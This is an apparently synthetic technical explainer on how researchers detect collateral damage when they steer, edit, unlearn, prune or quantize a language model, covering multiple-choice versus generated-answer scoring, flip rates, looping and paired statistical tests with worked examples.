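# What benchmarks, perplexity, KL divergence and instruction tests detect when a language model has been damaged

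## What has to be shown, and the checks available

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers often change how a trained model behaves by directly altering its weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs). Any deliberate change of this kind is an intervention. A degradation check compares the modified model with the original to test whether it has lost abilities or output quality beyond what the researchers meant to change.

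Suppose a chatbot will explain how to defraud an elderly relative. A researcher intervenes on its activations and asks again, and the model gives no usable explanation. The intervention may have stopped the model from helping with fraud, or it may have damaged the model so broadly that it can't explain anything well, including tax forms. The researcher can't tell which happened from the missing explanation alone.

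Broad damage of this sort does happen. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain-language request, such as one for a funnier tone, into a change to a model's activations. They tried 14 such requests on Llama-8B, a small open model, and had it reason through 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A second language model graded the replies. The average score for the requested behaviour rose from 2.78 to 3.34 out of 5, but accuracy fell from 64% to 46% and coherence from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5. With the request for an educational tone, accuracy was 24.7%, roughly what random guessing among four options would give. Putting the request into the prompt instead raised the behaviour score less, to 2.98, but did not reduce accuracy.

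Auto Steer uses steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. Editing replaces a particular fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) counts an edit as successful if answers about that fact change, even when the question is paraphrased, and answers to unrelated inputs stay the same. Unlearning tries to remove a body of knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both are usually done so that the model needs fewer resources to run, though pruning also has safety uses.

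### Damage as a rival explanation

The usual evidence that a safety intervention worked is a drop in the rate of harmful answers, lies, or correct answers about a forbidden subject. A model that outputs only noise has a rate of zero on all of these, so a drop is about equally good evidence that the intervention hit its target and that it broke the model. Testing the model on ordinary inputs helps distinguish the two, because general damage should reduce performance there and a well-aimed intervention should not.

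The crudest examples of damage come from unlearning. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, grades fluency from 0 to 2 in addition to measuring accuracy. Models trained with gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less probable, got fluency grades near zero in every round of unlearning. A model in that state fails on the target content only because it fails on everything.

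In the harder cases, damage does not explain the safety result, but that result alone cannot show this. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned a very small share of a model's weights and found that harmful compliance dropped sharply. When they had also disabled the model's ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, as one would expect of a wrecked model. Two other results suggest that general damage was not the cause. The pruned models did nearly as well as before on a broad set of ordinary benchmarks, with the largest loss in instruction following, and pruning a random set of weights of similar magnitude did not reproduce the effect. Without the benchmark results, there would be little reason to believe the paper's thesis that harmful generation depends on weights largely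 separable from those behind benign abilities.

Damage can also look like a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks whose answers are a single letter or word. Some of these models then answered safety questions in the same way, with a stray character. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier of unsafe content, labelled many of these replies unsafe. Fine-tuning had left the models unable to hold a conversation, but a reader who saw only the classifier's percentages would conclude that it had made them dangerous.

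One partial remedy is to give broken answers their own category. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited five models to resist orders to produce sexist content, and their grader sorted replies into sexist, fair, refusing and broken. This keeps gibberish from being counted as a fair answer. But it covers only replies to prompts about the targeted behavior, and a model can answer those well and still be damaged on other tasks.

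Damage to the model is the greatest concern when the safety result looks best. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of the Gemma model. For methods with an adjustable strength, a composite of eleven side-effect measures generally grew along with the effect on the target. A researcher who increases the strength until the bad behaviour disappears should therefore expect more collateral damage, and a degradation check at a lower strength does not rule out damage at the strength used for the headline result.

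### Tokens, probabilities and two ways to run a model

Most of the checks use the probabilities of individual tokens rather than whole answers. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a long passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is too small to work with easily, so researchers add the logarithms instead. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.05 has −3.0.

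Researchers can collect these probabilities in two ways, which expose different damage. Under teacher forcing, they feed the model a fixed text and record its prediction at each position. If the model would have chosen the wrong tenth token, it still predicts the eleventh from the correct one, because the text supplies it. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so a mistake stays in the context and can lead to more mistakes.

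A toy calculation gives an idea of the difference. Imagine damage that shifts half a percent of the probability, at every position, onto junk tokens. Under teacher forcing each correct token loses about 0.005 nats, which is easy to overlook. Now let the model write answers of 400 tokens, drawing each token at random according to its probability. About 87% of the answers will contain at least one piece of junk. Whether that ruins them depends on whether the model recovers after a bad token, and teacher forcing never puts the model in that position. (If the model always took its most probable token, the junk would not appear at all, so the way of generating matters too.)

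### Four families of check

| Check | What the model works on | What the researcher records | Kind of metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice benchmark | An exam question with its listed options | Whether the right option gets the highest probability | Capability |
| Perplexity on fixed text | An existing text, under teacher forcing | How probable the actual next tokens were, on average | Capability |
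| KL divergence on benign prompts | Ordinary inputs on which nothing should change, run through both models | How far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities lie | Distance |
| Tests of generated text | The model's own answer, in free generation | Correctness, obedience to instructions, repetition, or a judge's grade | Mostly capability |

Which family a result belongs to depends on how the test was run, not on the benchmark's name. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a paper on unlearning, scores MMLU by picking the most probable of the four options, so the model writes nothing. Sprejer and colleagues used questions from the same exam but made the model write out its reasoning, and they counted a reply without a marked answer as wrong. Their 18-point drop is therefore a result about generated text. A forced-choice run on the same steered model might have given quite a different result,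 because the model would not have had to sustain a line of reasoning. The word "perplexity" also covers different kinds of test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-2, an older model, compute the perplexity of what their fine-tuned models wrote, which tests generated text. The second row of the table is about the modified model's own probabilities on a text it did not write.

The last column of the table follows a distinction from research on compression, which includes quantization, pruning and other ways of shrinking a model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) separates capability metrics from distance metrics. A capability metric scores how well each model does a task, and the researcher then compares the two scores. A distance metric measures how far apart the two models' outputs are on the same input, whether the change is for better or worse.

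Gains and losses cancel in a capability metric. A model that gets ten more law questions wrong and ten more chemistry questions right keeps the same total. Dutta and colleagues found that under six quantization schemes, accuracy on seven benchmarks mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Gains and losses can still cancel when two models are compared directly. *Learning What to Forget* also reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the modified model's answer to the original's. A rate well below one half indicates failure and one near one half is the desired result, but a rate near one half would also occur if half the answers had become better and half worse.

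Distance metrics have the opposite weakness, because they register every change without showing whether it is harmful. A model that has become better at arithmetic will be some distance from the original, and so will one that now phrases its greetings differently. A distance close to zero is strong evidence that the model's behavior hasn't changed on the inputs tested. A large distance is a reason to read the model's answers.

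### Three ways to miss damage

A check's sensitivity is the size of the smallest degradation it reliably detects. An unchanged score rules out only damage above that size. Sensitivity can be poor for three reasons, and each needs a different fix.

The score may not depend on the damaged part. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also edited models to resist orders to lie, considering only edits that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text below 1.15 times its original value. These edits still made four models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to produce false statements when asked to for legitimate purposes such as fiction. Mostly, the models corrected the facts instead. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles does not depend on whether a model will go along with a fictional premise, so testing on more articles would not reveal this damage.

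The sample may be too small to show whether a model has been damaged. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out long working before it answers, to double-check itself less. Shorter working could mean that the steering had damaged the model. In an early test on 150 questions, accuracy changed by −4.7 points, with a 95% interval from −13.8 to +4.5, which is compatible with either a large loss or a modest improvement. The main test used all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with four answers to each. Accuracy changed by −0.82 points, with an interval from −1.42 to −0.21, and the working and answers together were 45.8% shorter. Vitenko had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points as harmless, and the whole interval is within that limit.

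Adding questions can make a small change detectable, and so can measuring a different outcome. *Keel* (2026), which describes a system for repairing a model by rewriting its weights, notes that with a few hundred questions, the standard error of accuracy is about as large as the hoped-for gain of a few points. By contrast, the share of answers that end in an endless loop falls by many standard errors when a repair works. That share should rise just as clearly when an intervention causes looping, but not when it leaves the text fluent and the facts wrong.

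Finally, the prompts may not test the damaged ability. In Vitenko's experiment, the loss depended heavily on difficulty. On MATH-500, a harder set graded in five levels, the steered model lost nothing at level 1 and 8.2 points at level 5. On competition problems it lost 7.0 points overall. A larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, lost 5.6 points on the competition problems but only 0.8 points on an easier set, where the original model solved 99.2% of the questions. Vitenko concludes that the easier set "cannot show that the larger models keep their reasoning quality".

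The measured damage also depends on the language of the prompts. On the smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues compared the side effects of 13 methods on English prompts with those on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Outside English, 11 of the methods caused a larger drop in how well answers addressed the instruction, and 9 caused a larger drop in fluency. One simple and common method adds the difference between average activations with and without the target concept. Its fluency loss, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages, so testing only in English would have understated the loss in those languages by more than half.

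Whether a prompt reveals the damage also depends on the intervention. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses one method to steer Llama-3.3-70B towards either compassion or honesty. Steering towards compassion lowered its MMLU score by 4 points, and steering towards honesty lowered it by about 16. The paper explains that the method corrects activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and that for honesty in this model, even neutral text falls on the wrong side. So the exam questions happened to trigger the honesty intervention. If they hadn't, the MMLU score would have been nearly unchanged, whatever the method did to inputs that do trigger it.

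### What compression can and cannot teach

Much of the best evidence on sensitivity comes from compression, because the goal there is simple. Dutta and colleagues say that a quantized model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so any change in behaviour, on any input, is unwanted. Researchers can also control how much they compress the model, by storing the weights in 8 bits or in 4, and see which checks detect a change first.

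A safety intervention has no such standard, because it is meant to change the model. A large distance from the original is a success on some prompts and a failure on others, and it can be hard to decide which is which. For example, the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues refused more harmless questions about financial advice. Researchers could count this as collateral damage or as the intended caution extending slightly too far, and the size of the reported degradation depends on that choice.

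Steering may also damage a model differently from quantization. Dutta and colleagues observe that quantization changes the log-probabilities of tokens much as symmetric random noise would. Steering pushes activations in one chosen direction, and the direction seems to matter more than the size of the push. Vitenko's steering vector lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.05 points, while random vectors of the same length did not lower it (the changes ran from 0 to +0.35 points). The evidence is limited to three random vectors in one small model, but it is a reason for caution about any rule, learned from quantized models, for estimating the loss of quality from the amount of change.

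## How a multiple-choice score is produced, and what it leaves out

Researchers who want to show that an intervention did not damage the rest of a model often report that the model's MMLU score barely changed. Dutta and colleagues call benchmark accuracy the main way to validate compression methods, and papers on steering and unlearning report it too. Under forced-choice scoring, the score reflects very little of the model's behaviour, because the researcher reads only four values from one prediction per question.

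### One question, step by step

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) reprints an MMLU question that describes two scenarios and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly morally wrong. In the first, the narrator brakes hard to avoid a ball in the road. In the second, the narrator teaches some children to play the xylophone. The options are that both acts are wrong (A), only the first is (B), only the second is (C), or neither is (D). The correct answer is D.

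The researcher builds a prompt from the question, the four options and the unfinished sentence "The correct answer is". In the common 5-shot version, five solved questions come first to show the model the format. The model then makes a single next-token prediction, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. The researcher compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, takes the highest as the model's answer, and marks it right if it matches the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of questions marked right. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

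Here are invented probabilities for an original model and a badly damaged one.

| Next token | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.64 | 0.011 |
| The four letters together | 0.96 | 0.020 |
| All other tokens | 0.04 | 0.980 |

Both models get the question right, but the modified model puts 98% of its probability on tokens that don't answer it, such as a line break or a stray bracket. Sampling the next token from these probabilities would produce one of the four letters about once in fifty tries.

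This doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how the four letters rank by probability. Damage that divides all four probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. In the example, D's log-probability has fallen by 4.1 nats, a roughly 60-fold drop in probability, but its lead over C has only shrunk from 1.1 nats to 0.8, and the answer changes only when that lead reaches zero.

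A researcher can detect this failure without running the model again by adding up the probabilities it has already computed for the four letters. The researcher should compare this sum with the original model's rather than with a fixed threshold, because even a healthy chat model may put little probability on a bare letter if it usually opens with a bracket or a full sentence.

A variant of forced-choice scoring compares the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter. The model still generates nothing, because the researcher supplies every token of every option.

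### What can go wrong after the first token

Letter scoring uses only the model's first token, so the score cannot show whether the model would go on to give an unreadable answer, ignore an instruction about length or format, make an error between two steps of a calculation, repeat itself, or fail to stop.

Such failures can ruin nearly every answer a model writes. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) examines TEAL, a method that saves computation by setting a share of a model's activations to zero. When the target share was 50%, between 96.4% and 99.2% of the answers to MATH-500 problems were loops, depending on the model. An answer counted as a loop if at least 80% of its four-word sequences were repeats. A typical answer began coherently and then repeated a short fragment until it hit the length limit. In one case, the model reached the correct value but never stated it as its answer,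 and the text ran to 28,560 characters.

Failure to stop is a separate problem from getting the answer wrong. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from several models. When they removed layer 24 from Mistral-7B, the model rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its task scores did not fall. So even a test of written answers can miss this problem if the grader only looks for the right result. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) records failure to stop separately from wrong answers, because an answer that ends normally can be wrong and one that hits the length limit may already contain the right result.

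### Scoring a written answer instead

To score a written answer, the researcher lets the model generate text, extracts its final choice, and compares that with the right one. This takes far more computation than a single prediction. The researcher also has to choose how to sample tokens, how long to let the model run, and what to do with a reply that contains no recognisable choice. Each of these decisions can change the score, so a low score may reflect lost knowledge or an inability to give an answer in the expected form.

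The two ways of scoring may disagree even for an undamaged model. Lyu and colleagues tested ten Llama- and Mistral-era models on MMLU in both ways and counted how often the written answer chose the same option as the highest-probability letter.

| Model | Accuracy, forced choice | Accuracy, written answer | Same option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 56.6% | 55.5% | 84.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.4% |
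| LLaMA-2-13B | 44.6% | 41.7% | 59.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 47.2% | 39.2% |

LLaMA-2-13B's two accuracies are only 3 points apart, although the two methods picked different options on about 41% of the questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct did much better when it wrote its answers, so forced choice doesn't always flatter a model. On the xylophone question, one model's highest-probability letter was C. Its written answer was B, with an explanation that trailed off into a nonsense word. (Both are wrong.)

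These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. A degradation check also compares two models under the same scoring, so a mismatch that was the same before and after the intervention would largely cancel out. But interventions can change the mismatch. In all three sizes of LLaMA-2, the chat version's written answers matched its forced-choice answers more often than the base version's did, by 8 to 17 points. If chat training can have this effect, other fine-tuning could plausibly have the opposite one.

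In their steering experiment, Sprejer and colleagues had models write replies to MMLU questions and mark the final answer with a tag. They drew three questions at random from each of the 57 subjects and ran all 171 under four conditions: no request for a behaviour, the request in the prompt, the request through Auto Steer, and both together. With 14 requests, that made 9,576 replies per model.

Steering damaged Llama-70B, the larger model in the study, less than the 8B model, whose accuracy fell by 18 points. The 70B model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 73.4%, and its coherence fell from 4.95 to 3.89 out of 5. The loss also varied by request. Steering the 8B model to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive lowered its accuracy from 64% to about 61%, while steering it to be humorous or emotional lowered it to about a third. Adding the request to the prompt as well as steering recovered some of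 the lost accuracy, raising it to 52.9% on the 8B model and 79.0% on the 70B model.

Accuracy and coherence fell together. Replies with a coherence grade near 1 were correct 30–35% of the time, and those with a grade of 5 were correct 70–90% of the time. This suggests that the model lost much of its accuracy because its reasoning became incoherent as it wrote, though the correlation across individual replies was only moderate (about 0.3).

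It is unclear how much knowledge the steered models retained. Untagged replies counted as wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly but tagged only a quarter of its answers would score 25%, the same as random guessing. The 24.7% under the request for an educational tone therefore doesn't show that the answers were random. The study didn't include a forced-choice run, which would have helped to distinguish missing tags from random answers. It also tested only one steering method, at the vendor's default strength, and a weaker setting might have lowered the score less.

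### Why accuracy stays level while answers change

Two models scored the same way can have equal accuracy and still give different answers. The quantized models that Dutta and colleagues studied mostly kept their accuracy, although many of their answers flipped between right and wrong. This is surprising at first, because one would expect random disturbance to do much more harm than good. With four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer can become right only by changing to the correct one.

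The top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choice, explains this. A small disturbance can change the model's answer only when the margin is small, and models tend to have smaller margins on questions they get wrong. For Llama-2-70B-chat on MMLU, the average top margin was 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. When Dutta and colleagues quantized this model to 4 bits with one common method, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones for all five models and five quantization schemes in their comparison, typically about twice as often, though the ratio ranged from about 1.5 to nearly 5.

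A worked example shows how this keeps accuracy level. Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The intervention changes 5% of the right answers, which is 30, and 13% of the wrong ones, which is 52. Suppose also that half of the 52 land on the right option. (If the three remaining options were equally likely, only a third would, but Dutta and colleagues found that the odds are usually better than that.)

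| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Original model wrong | 26 | 374 | 400 |
| Total | 596 | 404 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.6%, but 56 answers (5.6%) have flipped between right and wrong. Another 26 have moved from one wrong option to another. Dutta and colleagues don't count these changes as flips, but they report that including them would raise the count on MMLU by 43%, close to the 46% in this example.

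The change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, and the flip rate is the gains plus the losses, each divided by the number of questions. So the flip rate is never smaller than the change in accuracy, and it can be many times larger. Scoring both models on the same questions provides all the data needed for the table. Whether the loss of 0.4 points is distinguishable from zero depends on the sample size.

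Flips are harder to interpret. They cluster on questions where the original model was nearly undecided, so many are probably guesses that came out differently the second time. The 26 gains in the example don't suggest that the intervention taught the model anything, and some of the 30 losses may have been lucky guesses originally. The flip rate therefore depends on both how hard the questions are and how much the model has changed. The same 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that may or may not turn into visible degradation, but they also found that their quantized models wrote worse answers in conversation.

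Gains and losses may cancel less neatly under safety interventions than under noise-like disturbances such as quantization. A steering vector could raise the probability of the letter A on every question. The model would then gain correct answers where A is right and lose them elsewhere, and accuracy would fall. Accuracy might detect that sort of damage better than it detects quantization, but researchers can only find out by counting gains and losses separately.

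### Removing layers

The contrast between multiple-choice scores and written reasoning is sharpest in experiments that remove whole layers. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each adds something to the previous layer's output. If a layer adds very little, a researcher might hope to delete it without much harm.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of consecutive layers whose output differed least from its input. They joined the remaining layers and usually retrained the model briefly to repair the join. MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat until they had removed 45–55% of the layers from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B and about 20% from Qwen models. After that it dropped abruptly to the level of guessing.

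A model can lose a third of its layers with no effect on its MMLU score, but other measures worsen after far fewer layers are removed. Dutta and colleagues found that flips on MMLU rose almost linearly as they dropped layers from Llama-2-13B, even while accuracy hardly changed. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers lowered Llama-2-70B's score on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a calculation.

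Two of their results suggest that whether the damage shows up depends on more than whether the model has to write. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell as soon as they removed any layers. When they ran MMLU with written reasoning, accuracy again stayed flat over a fairly wide range of cuts. They concluded that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge, and that the number of tokens the model writes matters less. The MMLU result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the original model scored about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without, so the written version was a poor measure of its knowledge even before the cuts. Still, asking for written reasoning before the answer isn't enough to expose this kind of damage.

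Longer and harder reasoning tasks do expose the damage. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were removed. The paper's introduction places the collapse at one removed layer and its fuller results place it at two or three, so the exact point is unclear. The smaller model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile, and its performance fell sharply after it lost one layer.

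One visible symptom was looping, which Wang and colleagues defined as some sequence of 30 tokens occurring at least ten times in a text. With one method of choosing layers, removing one layer from Qwen3-8B raised the share of looping texts from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Fine-tuning reduced the share to between 0% and 3%, but accuracy on long problems remained well below the original model's. One fine-tuned model worked through a competition problem without any verbatim repetition and confidently answered 5, when the right answer was 110. Suppressing loops during sampling with a strong penalty on repeated tokens lowered accuracy from 48% to 12% in the models with one layer removed.

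A loop count can also fall because the damage has become worse. *ShortOPD* (2026) removed layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that repetition increased steadily up to 12 removed layers. Beyond that, the text became so incoherent that loops no longer formed.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of each model's layers and then fine-tuned it on answers that the original model had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered to nearly 90% of its original accuracy on a group of multiple-choice benchmarks that included MMLU, but to only 63.4% on tasks that required written answers. The cuts had lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and even fine-tuning every weight on GSM8K's own training questions raised it to only 51.5%.

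Some of the errors were very basic. One model, calculating how many eggs a flock lays, multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. In code, models closed a square bracket with a round one. Removing certain single layers from Qwen and Llama sharply lowered maths and coding scores while the writing stayed largely fluent, so these errors weren't just side effects of garbled text.

Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing by asking questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only whether the correct digit was the most probable first token. This is forced-choice scoring with ten options. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy on this test was 29%. So a single prediction can reveal damage to a computation if answering the question requires that computation. MMLU misses this damage partly because it scores only one token and partly because many of its questions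 test stored knowledge. A researcher without enough compute to generate long answers could still add a few hundred arithmetic questions of this kind.

These layer-removal experiments show that a model can keep its multiple-choice score after losing its ability to reason in writing. They don't show how often a steering vector or a fact edit would have this effect, because removing layers is much cruder than most safety interventions and affects the model on every prompt.

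### Unlearned models, and what a fall in MMLU does show

Unlearning is an example closer to safety work. One common method, negative preference optimisation, trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable. Two released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way write incoherent text whatever the prompt. Both still score about 55% on forced-choice MMLU, which is more than twice the level of guessing and roughly 10 points below the best-preserved model unlearned from the same original. A reader who saw only that score would expect a somewhat weaker model.

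MMLU does detect some severe damage. A third version, trained with a method that combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on text to keep, scores 24.9%, about what guessing would produce. Its written answers are also degenerate. If an intervention damages the model so badly that the right letter is no longer more probable than the others, accuracy drops towards 25%, which is easy to detect without a sensitive test.

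MMLU can also detect damage that looks mild when measured by how well the model predicts fixed text. Llama-2-70B's MMLU accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing once Gromov and colleagues had removed 40–50% of its layers and repaired the join. Its error in predicting ordinary web text rose only slowly through the same range, with no jump where MMLU accuracy fell.

MMLU is also good for detecting the loss of stored knowledge, because under forced-choice scoring the model can't lose marks for refusing, running out of space or leaving out an answer tag. If accuracy falls by much more than sampling error, the model has become worse at ranking the right option above the others.

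That still doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. When the version that scored 24.9% was fine-tuned further on GSM8K, its MMLU accuracy rose to 54.7%. School arithmetic teaches a model almost nothing about law or medicine, so most of what it needed for those questions must have survived the unlearning in a form it could no longer use.

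## How many questions it takes to rule out a small loss

Papers on interventions often report no significant difference in accuracy from the original model. This means only that the researchers didn't detect a loss, and a test with few questions can miss a large one. For instance, Vitenko's early test on 150 questions could not rule out a loss of 13 points.

### Choosing a tolerance

To show that a model is intact, a researcher has to choose a tolerance, the largest loss that would still count as "intact", and rule out any larger loss. A non-inferiority test does this by checking whether the confidence interval (the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data) excludes every loss larger than the tolerance. It usually uses a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, and only the end with the larger loss matters. If the tolerance is 2 points, an interval from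 a 1.6-point loss to a 0.8-point gain passes, while an interval from a 3-point loss to a 1-point gain fails. Both intervals include zero, so neither change is statistically significant.

An equivalence test limits gains as well as losses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) counts a faster version of a model as equivalent to the full one only if the 90% interval for the change in a judge's rating lies between −0.3 and +0.3 points. The one-sided test is usually enough for a degradation check, because a gain in accuracy isn't damage.

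A loss can be statistically significant and still fall within the tolerance, so the conclusion depends on how large the tolerance is. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. It still called the results equivalent, because the differences were at most 4.8 points and its tolerance was 10. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies a stricter tolerance of 3 points by comparing it with a difference users would notice, the gain of at least 5.2 points from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one. Researchers could justify the tolerance for a safety intervention in the same way.

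They should also choose it before seeing the results, since almost any result passes if the tolerance is wide enough. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on activations, labels its 7-point tolerance as exploratory because a reviewer suggested it after the main outcomes were known. Most papers don't state a tolerance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found none with a numerical tolerance set in advance. The claims could still be correct. Eleven had enough detail to assess, and Singh estimates that ten of those used enough questions for a 2-point tolerance.

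### The error of a difference between two scores

The width of the interval depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from sampling these questions rather than others. Each question gets a score of −1 if only the original model got it right, +1 if only the modified model did, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy.

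The square of each score is 1 if the answer flipped and 0 otherwise, so the average square is the flip rate, *f*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or *f* − δ², where δ is the change in accuracy. When δ is small, its square hardly matters (a 2-point change contributes 0.0004, compared with 0.1 for a 10% flip rate). Averaging over *N* questions divides the variance by *N*, which gives

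standard error ≈ √(*f* / *N*).

Mostly the same questions are hard for both models, so an unlucky draw of questions lowers both scores together and largely cancels out of the difference. Researchers sometimes ignore this and treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. Each accuracy *p* then has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, and the standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At 50% accuracy, 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.5, which takes the place of the flip rate *f*. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that with a 10% flip rate, this makes the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times too large.

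In the previous section's example, 30 answers were lost and 26 gained on 1,000 questions. The paired standard error is 0.75 points, and the 90% interval runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. If the researcher treats the scores as independent, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from a 4.0-point loss to a 3.2-point gain. The same answers therefore pass a 2-point tolerance only under the paired analysis. To do that analysis, the researcher has to save the result for each question, because it can't be done from the standard errors that evaluation software prints beside each accuracy.

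The pairing works for any score, including grades and probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' scores on each question, divided by √*N*. Miller also warns that questions about the same passage are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for this made the standard error of a model's score three times as large. Repeated answers to one question are not independent either, so the researcher should average them before computing the error.

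### Counting only the disagreements

Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test. The test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong, because these don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the intervention left accuracy unchanged, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of at least as many losses as the researcher observed among the same number of flips.

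With 30 losses among 56 flips, the p-value is 0.34, so there is no sign of a real decline. With 40 losses and 16 gains, the flip rate would have been the same, but the p-value would have been below 0.001. The test is one-sided because only losses count as evidence of degradation. It can detect a loss, but a high p-value doesn't rule one out. To rule out a loss, the researcher still needs the interval and a tolerance.

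### What each test size can detect

Suppose a researcher accepts a 5% chance of flagging an undamaged model and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real loss (80% power). The measured drop must exceed 1.645 standard errors to count as significant. The true drop must be 0.842 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of measured drops to exceed it. The smallest detectable drop is therefore about 2.49 × √(*f* / *N*).

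The table assumes that 10% of answers flip. The last column shows what happens if the researcher ignores the pairing and accuracy is about 50%.

| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable drop, paired | Same, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |
| MMLU, ten questions per subject | 570 | 3.3 points | 7.4 points |
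| IFEval, a test of instruction following | 541 | 3.4 points | 7.6 points |
| MMLU, three questions per subject | 171 | 6.0 points | 13.4 points |

The paired column also shows the strictest practical tolerance for each test. With 541 questions, an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test at a tolerance of 3.4 points, but would usually fail at a tolerance of 1 point. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* used 542 tasks and a tolerance of 3 points, close to the 3.4-point limit. Its 4-bit models narrowly missed the 5% threshold for non-inferiority at two sizes, with corrected p-values of 0.051.

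Sprejer and colleagues used 171 questions for each steering request. The average drop of 18 points on the 8B model is far too large to be due to chance. But some requests caused a drop of only about 3 points, or five questions, which is too small to distinguish from no loss. The data also can't rule out a loss twice as large for those requests.

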